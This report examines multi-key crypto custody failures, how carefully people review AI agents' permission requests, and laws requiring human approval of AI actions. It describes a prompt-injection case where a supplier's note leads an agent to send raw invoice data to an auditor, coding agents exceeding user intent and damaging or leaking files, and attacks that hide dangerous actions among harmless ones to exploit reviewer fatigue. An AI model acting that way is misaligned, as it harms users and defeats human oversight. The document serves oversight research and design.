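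## Cryptographic keys: when several signatures hide one controller

Nobody can use rank to override a rule that software enforces, unlike in a cockpit, where a captain can overrule a first officer. Cryptocurrency companies guard large sums with rules of this kind, under which money moves only with signatures from enough cryptographic keys. A key is a long secret number needed to make a digital signature, which anyone can then check. Thieves have still taken billions of dollars from accounts with these rules, often because all the signatures depended on one company or one computer system.

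A t-of-n rule requires signatures from a quorum of any t of the n listed keys. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing t and n. Requiring every key means that losing one locks the owner out, while requiring only a few of many gives a thief more ways to collect enough. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance each year of losing their key and a 5% chance of having it stolen. Requiring all five signatures leaves a 23% chance of losing access, and requiring two leaves a 2.3% chance of theft. Requiring three reduces both risks to about 0.1%, but only if the loss or theft of one key doesn't make the loss or theft of another more likely.

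### Splitting a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that any t shares recover it and fewer reveal nothing. For t = 2 it uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The shares are the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, with values 10, 13 and 16. The holders of the first and third shares can calculate that the slope is (16 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3, so the line's value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. Someone with only the first share learns nothing about that value, because a line through one point could have any value at x = 0. For t = 3 the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the sums with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint either.

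Secret sharing has a weakness when the secret is a signing key. To sign anything, a computer has to combine the shares, and it then has the whole key and could sign again on its own.

Cryptocurrency companies avoid this in two ways. A multisig wallet lists n separate keys, and the software that controls the money requires valid signatures from t of them. The record shows which keys signed. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder has a share of a single key, and the holders' computers jointly produce one signature without assembling that key. Outsiders see an ordinary signature and usually cannot tell who took part. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that with multisig, a thief who has t keys has full control of the wallet.

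Both methods prove that t keys or shares were used, but not that t people considered the matter. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a proposed design for payment systems, says that a threshold signature shows that enough shares were used, but not that the organisation authorised the payment. A program can sign automatically, and an AI agent with access to t keys could meet the quorum by itself.

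Software can at least refuse to count one key twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a t-of-n rule for the people who govern AI agents, and the software rejected a duplicated key in all 1,000 trials. But the software only compares keys, so it would count a person with two different registered keys as two people.

### Counting controllers instead of keys

The effective quorum is the smallest number of independent parties who together control enough keys to meet the formal quorum. It can be far lower than the formal quorum, as users of the Ronin bridge found in March 2022. A bridge lets people move tokens between blockchains, usually by locking a token on one and issuing a copy on the other. The Ronin bridge released money once it had signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approve withdrawals.

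Sky Mavis, the games company behind Ronin, controlled four of the nine keys. In November 2021, while Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, a related organisation called Axie DAO allowed it to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the official account of the theft, says the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. An intruder who got into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could therefore obtain five signatures. The company took six days to notice the theft because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

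Before the delegation, the effective quorum was two parties, Sky Mavis and any one other validator. The delegation reduced it to one. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 5% chance each year of breaking into any one party, independently of the others. Under the same five-of-nine rule, the annual chance of losing five keys would have been about 1 in 30,000 if nine separate parties had held them, about 1 in 88 with four keys at Sky Mavis, and 1 in 20 with the forgotten delegation.

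Harmony's bridge lost about $100 million three months later. Mudit Gupta, a security officer at another blockchain company, found that any two of five keys could move the funds, according to The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of 72 bridge hacks, gives the rule as two of four, based on blockchain data. The difference hardly matters, because Harmony stored the keys itself. The attacker decrypted several of them, although Harmony said, in a statement quoted by Security Affairs, that it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine could read more than one.

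Harmony's precautions also show that the effective quorum depends on the threat. Keeping the keys on different machines might have forced a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, making the effective quorum two, but it was only one against an intruder who could move around the company's network.

Multichain, another bridge, used a threshold scheme, with key shares on servers that different people operated. On 21 May 2023 Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. With him gone, the operators found that they could no longer log in, and the team disclosed that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account (Crowdfund Insider, *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities*, 2023). In July about $126 million left the bridge without authorisation. Access to his account was enough to move the money, but outsiders could not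 tell this from the valid signatures they had seen.

The table gives the effective quorum against an intruder in five cases. The entries for Force Bridge and AFX Trade are based on evidence from Ahmadvand and colleagues.

| Bridge | Written rule | Who controlled the keys | Effective quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Sky Mavis had four and could use a fifth | 1 |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 (or of 4) | Harmony stored them | 1 |
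| Multichain, 2023 | Threshold scheme | One person's cloud account | 1 |
| Force Bridge, 2025 | 3 of 4 | One company ran all four validators | 1 |
| AFX Trade, 2026 | Two-thirds of votes among 7 | AFX ran all seven validators | 1 |

### Bybit: separate signers, one screen

Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that the exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a multisig wallet that required three of six signatures. On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave thieves control of the wallet. About $1.46 billion was gone within 13 blocks, or roughly three minutes. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and it did not depend on one party holding several keys.

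All three signers checked what they were approving on the same web page, which belonged to Safe Wallet, the company that supplied the multisig software. The attackers had altered what the signers saw, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe Wallet's systems and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes that the code affected only Bybit's wallets, so Safe Wallet's other customers had no reason to raise an alarm.

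Bybit's effective quorum was still three if counted by keys, but one compromised system was behind every approval, as at Bangladesh Bank in 2016. Adding signers who used the same page would not have helped. Citibank's three reviewers had also misread one screen in the same way, though that screen was accurate.

The signers kept their keys on small hardware devices, which can show the details of a transaction separately from the web page. According to an analyst quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without checking the full details on the devices. Carelessness is probably not the only explanation, since people who have approved many honest transfers have little reason to expect that the next one will differ from its description.

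### The thefts of 2026

Signers were deceived again on 1 April 2026, when the trading platform Drift lost about $285 million. A council of five people controlled Drift's settings, and any two could approve a change. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the thieves induced two members to unknowingly sign transactions that handed over administrative control. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* reports that, to prepare, the thieves had people meet Drift's employees in person over several months.

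Two other controls were missing. Approvals on Drift's blockchain normally lapse after about 90 seconds, but these were of a kind that never expires, so the thieves could keep them until they were ready. Days before the theft, Drift had also moved to a new council arrangement with no delay before approved changes took effect. The thieves emptied the accounts in about 12 minutes, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses*.

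On 18 April thieves took about $292 million from a bridge run by KelpDAO. The bridge's rules required only one verifier, a service operated by LayerZero Labs, to confirm what had happened on the other blockchain, and the thieves fed it false information. LayerZero's report found that KelpDAO had gone from two verifiers to one, while KelpDAO said LayerZero had approved the arrangement, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. LayerZero later admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. About 47% of applications on LayerZero's network had a similar arrangement at the time, according to ForkLog.

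AFX Trade's case in July was closer to Ronin's. The thieves obtained the keys of five of AFX's seven validators, which gave them 7,142 votes when the bridge required 6,667, according to Halborn's *Explained*. AFX ran all seven validators, and one internal management system had privileged access to all of them.

Threshold schemes failed too. In May, a new THORChain signer who should have held only a share of a key exploited a flaw in the signing software to rebuild the whole key, and took $11 million. Chainflip later lost $12 million in a transaction with a valid signature, although signing was supposed to require 100 of 150 validators and the company replaced the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that Chainflip says it has found out how the key was exposed but has not published the explanation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what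 the effective quorum was.

In September, thieves took $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget (Mascellino, *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach*, 2026). Bitget said its initial review found that no private key had been compromised (EconoTimes, *Bitget Says Initial Investigation Found No Private-Key Compromise*, 2026). If that holds up, even knowing exactly who held the keys would not have revealed the weakness.

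The pattern has persisted. Ahmadvand and colleagues sort bridge hacks into those that exploited a bug in the code and those in which the code worked as intended. Since 2023, hacks without a bug have accounted for 88% of losses, and every one of them repeated a kind of failure already known by the end of 2022. Theft of enough keys to meet a quorum has been the most costly kind, with losses of $1.1 billion since 2021. Nobody has counted the multisig wallets that were not breached, though, so these records of thefts can't show how often a quorum rule fails.

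### Finding out who holds the keys

Anyone can see a multisig wallet's quorum on the blockchain, but not who holds the keys. A company that wants others to trust the quorum has to disclose the keyholders. Their names alone are not enough, because separate firms can depend on the same supplier. Ahmadvand and colleagues ask whether a bridge's verifiers share an organisation, a cloud or other infrastructure account, an upstream provider, or the software that reads the other blockchain. Ronin would have failed the check for a shared organisation, and Multichain would have failed the check for a shared account.

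They report that in 21 of 29 hacks that involved no bug, blockchain data showed the fatal weakness before the theft. This seems optimistic, because their appendix cites blockchain data for only 11 incidents and relies on documents published after the theft for Ronin and Multichain. Users could not have discovered a forgotten delegation or a personal cloud account by counting addresses.

Sky Mavis responded to the theft by increasing its validators from nine to 11, with a long-term goal of more than 100. More validators raise the effective quorum only if other parties run them. LayerZero's new default requires all three verifiers to agree. This protects against one verifier being deceived, but three that rely on the same source of information could be deceived together.

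Signers can reduce this kind of dependence by using different devices and software. If THORChain's signers had run several independently written programs, a flaw in one might not have exposed the whole key, though making different programs sign jointly is harder and gives developers more code to secure. The change is simpler for a multisig wallet, where one signer can read the transaction through a different supplier's software, on a device that the other signers' supplier can't update.

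A signer needs to see what the transaction will do, in words and amounts. A hardware screen that shows a string of code is independent of the web page, but most people can't interpret the code and will rely on the web page instead. At Bybit, a plain warning that the transaction would change who controlled the wallet might have led one of the three signers to refuse.

### Limits, delays and expiry

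Other repairs assume that somebody will eventually get enough signatures by fraud. A spending limit caps what they can take. Ahmadvand and colleagues give a simple bound:

loss ≤ C + r × T

With a withdrawal limit, thieves can take at most C + rT, where C is the most that can leave at once, r is the rate at which that allowance refills, and T is the time it takes to notice the theft and stop all withdrawals. If the allowance is $1 million, refills at $1 million a day, and withdrawals stop after one hour, thieves could take about $1.04 million. They took about $540 million from Ronin. The company needed six days to notice, but even with that delay, this limit would have kept the loss to $7 million.

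The bound disappears if the stolen keys can also raise the limit, so people who don't hold those keys need to control the limit and the emergency stop. The same limit would also make an honest customer wait nine days to withdraw $10 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues work for the Monad Foundation, which supports a blockchain that uses such bridges. They calculate that limits and an emergency stop would have cut the losses in their catalogue from $3.52 billion to $123 million. They chose the $1 million and one-hour figures, so the result is better evidence that limits reduce losses than of how much a real bridge would save.

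Delays matter most for acts that hand over control, as the transactions at Bybit and Drift did. In four of the seven bridge hacks where the timing is known, thieves emptied the bridge within an hour of changing its owner or settings. Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend a 48-hour wait before such a change takes effect, with a way to cancel it. The wait has to be long enough for a person to react. According to Unchained's *Arbitrum-based AFX Trade drained of $24 million*, the dispute period on AFX's bridge lasted 200 seconds, after which the bridge released the money as designed. A long delay can also hold up an urgent security fix, so there is good reason to let a small group stop withdrawals at once but require a larger one to change anything.

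Making permissions and approvals expire is probably the easiest fix. If Axie DAO's permission had lapsed at the end of December 2021, the intruder at Sky Mavis would have had four signatures and needed a fifth from somebody else. If the approvals at Drift had lapsed after 90 seconds, the thieves would have had to deceive both members at nearly the same moment. Renewing a permission takes a little work, which prompts somebody to ask whether it is still needed.

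### What a signature cannot prove

None of these measures can prove that two keys belong to two people. Anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like, so Ahmadvand and colleagues do not treat distinct addresses as evidence of independence. When thieves used two-thirds of the voting power on Gravity Bridge in May 2026, nobody had disclosed whether the signers were independent, so the bridge's effective quorum is unknown. Conversely, several teams told Ahmadvand and colleagues that an account with a single key was controlled by several people who privately held shares of the key, but the blockchain could not confirm this.

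An auditor can watch each holder create a key in a separate place, which is good evidence that different people controlled the keys that day. A holder can later copy the key or lend it to a colleague without leaving a trace. A company that appoints its own co-signers knows whom it gave the keys to, unlike a stranger reading a blockchain, but it still can't tell from a signature whether the holder or a borrower made it.

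## How carefully people check what AI agents ask them to approve

Even the right person may approve a request they have barely read. People who sign off on an AI agent's actions see a long run of requests, nearly all harmless, and tend to miss the rare harmful one.

### Rare targets and repeated warnings

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers screening simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

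Some of this is a reasonable response to the odds. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such decisions, gives a rule for keeping total costs as low as possible. A searcher should report a target only if the evidence is more likely to come from a target than from a harmless item by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × F/M

where p is the share of items that contain a target, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If the two costs are equal, the factor is 1 when half the items contain a target and 99 when 1% do. It falls back to 1 if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. A co-signer who knows that harmful requests are rare, but not how much damage one could do, will therefore tend to approve too readily.

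Searchers also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to this. Feedback can also make people miss more targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned whether each decision had been right. People who approve an agent's actions get similar feedback, because almost everything they approve turns out fine.

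Habituation is the decline in attention that follows many harmless requests. In one experiment, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures, according to *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*. This is partly efficient, since rereading the same text takes less time. Habituation becomes dangerous when a harmful request looks like the harmless ones before it.

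### How often people catch a dangerous request

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from programming. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask permission before they act. People who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions can become habituated to the requests, which is called approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

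Many users avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Crews at Minot similarly gradually adopted quicker ways of checking missiles. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

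For a better measure, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

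The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

A second signature would not have helped much. If two testers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%, or about 10% after 50 requests. Two people who had seen the same run of harmless requests would probably catch fewer, because both would have the same reason to stop reading.

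Programmers generally describe themselves as more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

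Many try to save their attention for risky requests, and 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is sensible, but it works only if people can see the risk in the request. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, even though approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen, with some reports involving both. We can't tell from these numbers how often approval works, because people publish reports when something goes wrong, not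 when they refuse a bad request.

Habituation may also affect people who review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software. They approved 30.1% of these changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

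Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code were improving, and the study did not measure code quality. Even at the end, the reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, far below the 97% approval rate for permission requests.

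### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the evidence of harm is not in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

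Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user lets the agent send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. A person who judges each step separately can approve every step and still allow the forbidden result.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen to connect the steps. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect. In the example, it would state that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer judges whether this breaks the rule and can open the records behind the statement.

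They compared this screen with three others, using 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
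| Exact action, user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment for differences such as task and workflow length, volunteers who saw the consequence screen had a 7.9 percentage point lower approval rate for unsafe requests. But the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. Their approval rate for legitimate requests was also 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher. They took about five seconds less per decision, and this difference is slightly more certain, although its interval nearly reaches zero.

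Showing people the full log instead of a short description brought the larger improvement. It cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, but more than doubled the time per decision. Stating the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these whether or not the screen stated it.

Unsafe requests would be much rarer in practice than in the experiment. If 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved the same shares of unsafe and legitimate requests as the volunteers did, the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe requests than the short description, but block about 58 more legitimate ones. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of the unsafe requests than the volunteers did.

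The volunteers saw only correct summaries, but in real use a monitoring program would have to work out where the contents of each file came from. In a separate test, the program detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could see only part of the agent's activity, it detected 64% of the violations that built up over several steps. A reviewer who trusted the summary would probably approve the violations the program missed.

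The same program can also block actions without asking anyone. This cut one agent's unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The two tests are not directly comparable, but blocking unsafe actions automatically seems to work better than describing them to a person.

### Deferring to a capable machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The machine's track record discourages people from challenging it, much as a captain's rank discourages a first officer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that relying on automation also erodes the skills reviewers need, so they are least prepared to step in when the machine fails. Much of their evidence comes from older automation and chatbots.

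*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

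In a newer comparison, Anthropic gave its classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers had reviewed. The classifier is an AI system that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It let through only six that the testers had refused.

The number of commands stopped depends heavily on whether a tester can overrule the classifier. If an action needed approval from both, the pair would stop 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If a tester could overrule the classifier's refusals and decided as the testers did, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both refused. People would probably look harder at a command that software had already flagged, so the actual drop should be smaller. The testers also caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed,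 compared with 15% of those it blocked.

A reviewer is right to defer to a machine when tests show that the machine makes fewer serious mistakes on that kind of decision, and the reviewer has no relevant information that the machine lacks. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat an instruction to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the shared copy.

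A good approval request would ask users about what they intended, such as whether they wanted to overwrite a shared copy, because they know the answer. Software may already be better than people at judging whether a command is dangerous. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people do engage when asked about what they want.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable, because an 11% miss rate for dangerous commands is far too high when the damage is permanent. But the recommendation helps only if the reviewers are much more careful than the testers were.

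The company also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot bias it toward approval. Human reviewers might likewise benefit from looking at the proposed action before reading the agent's reasons for it.

### Planted tests

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns at once that it was a test, and screeners who miss too many must retrain. The system is mainly meant to train screeners and measure their performance, but planted targets may also help people find real ones.

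Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real trials contained a T. The students found significantly more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 probe trials with feedback to 250 real ones, whether the probes were scattered among the real trials or grouped in a single block. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

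When people had to look for both Ts and Os, the planted trials helped them most in finding the letter that appeared more often in those trials. Planting requests to delete files may therefore do little to help a co-signer notice a request that would leak them.

Planted targets seem to work by making real ones feel more common, so an organisation might need many planted targets. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, it would have to add about 110 planted dangerous requests to every 1,000 real requests to make 10% of the total dangerous.

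It is unclear whether planted tests are better than a second person. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also caused more false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, although Becker and colleagues cite another study in which it did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

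The strongest reason to plant tests is to measure what share of dangerous requests co-signers catch. An organisation can do this by occasionally swapping in the text of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did. The system must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing.

### Fewer and fuller requests

Asking less often should leave people with more attention for each request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. In a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was asked about every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was asked about only the riskiest 64%.

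In the same simulation, an attacker could hide a dangerous action by putting harmless ones before it. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the system required human approval for most routine actions, and never if it required approval for only a quarter of them. These results follow from the reviewer fatigue that Turan assumed, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

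In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 60% of these overreaching actions.

Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first or forbid the action. This reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They mostly chose "ask first", then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

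People may have felt protected because they had set the rules, though the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. And 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to matter, so reducing the number of requests might still help someone who faces hundreds a day.

Fuller approval requests could help more. Zhong and colleagues built a filing system that holds all of an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews the overall result and accepts or rejects it. The system interrupts the task only for sensitive access, such as reading a password, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary set-up and needed less input from users. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, it was left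 for the user to find in the final review.

If a person reviews the work only at the end, one early mistake can spoil hours of it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps. For long tasks, one review at the end of each stage would be a good compromise, provided the agent does nothing irreversible between reviews.

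## Rules that already require human approval of AI actions

Several laws and company policies already require people to approve what an AI system does. Most specify who must approve an action, but few specify how carefully that person must review it. The requirement closest to a two-person rule is in the EU's AI Act and does not apply until December 2027.

### Two people to confirm a match

Remote biometric identification uses AI to recognise people from their faces or other physical traits without their active involvement, for example by comparing a security camera still with a database of photographs from the internet. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

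The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to *Recital 73* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory notes. The recital also makes the rule easy to satisfy, because the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. The article does not stop the second person from hearing the first person's answer, so many of these checks could be primed, like those of the hospital nurses.

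Two people looking at the same pair of pictures are also likely to make the same mistake. The system picks out the closest faces in a database, so even a false match will usually look like the person sought. Suppose each checker would confirm 20% of false matches. Both would confirm 4% if their errors were independent, but 12% if their errors had what Swain and Guttmann's scale calls high dependence. A different kind of evidence, such as where the person was that day, would probably help more than a third checker.

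The rule does not cover systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore remove the second check where it matters most, because a false match in these uses can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* calls for a judge or an independent authority to authorise each police use of real-time identification in public places, in advance except in urgent cases. A judge has less reason than a fellow officer to go along with the officer making the request. But the judge approves the search before there is any match, so this approval can't catch a false one.

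Some systems fall outside the definition. The European Commission gives the example of a camera at a stadium entrance that checks for banned people. It does not count as remote because visitors actively step in front of it, so Article 14(5) would not stop a steward from turning a fan away based only on the system's match.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements for the group that includes remote biometric identification are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

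Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private company that starts using a system in November 2027 might therefore never have to follow the two-person rule.

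### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. The statement does not specify how many people must decide or what they must check, and it gives neither country a way to verify what the other does.

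The US Congress adopted a similar policy in its defence authorisation act for 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the provision that AI should not compromise the working of nuclear weapons, the validation of orders, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", which usually expresses a view without creating enforceable duties.

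This wording protects the steps missile crews perform, such as authenticating an order. Those steps would not stop a genuine order based on a mistake, such as an AI system's false report of an attack.

### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military starts to use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

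The directive is unusually specific about what the officials must verify. Before the weapon enters use, they must confirm that:

- tests have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it
- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- trained operators can understand its controls and switch its functions on and off
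- the military can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The officials approve a type of weapon rather than each attack, which is closer to signing a drug's master production record than to releasing a batch. Once in use, the weapon may select many targets without anyone co-signing. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring a new review when the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. This matters for AI because a software update can make a weapon behave quite differently from the one the officials approved.

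The armed service that wants the weapon decides whether to submit it for review. A working group advises on whether a review is necessary, but only when asked. The same group supports all three officials, so if it misunderstands a test result, all three may approve the weapon for the same wrong reason.

Some weapons need no senior review, including systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, as long as they target objects and not people. This exemption is sensible because a missile may arrive before a second person could sign off. The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, such as an AI agent that attacks an enemy's computers.

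The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if any one of the four reviewing officials requests it. Two people, the requesting official and the deputy secretary, can then take the place of three.

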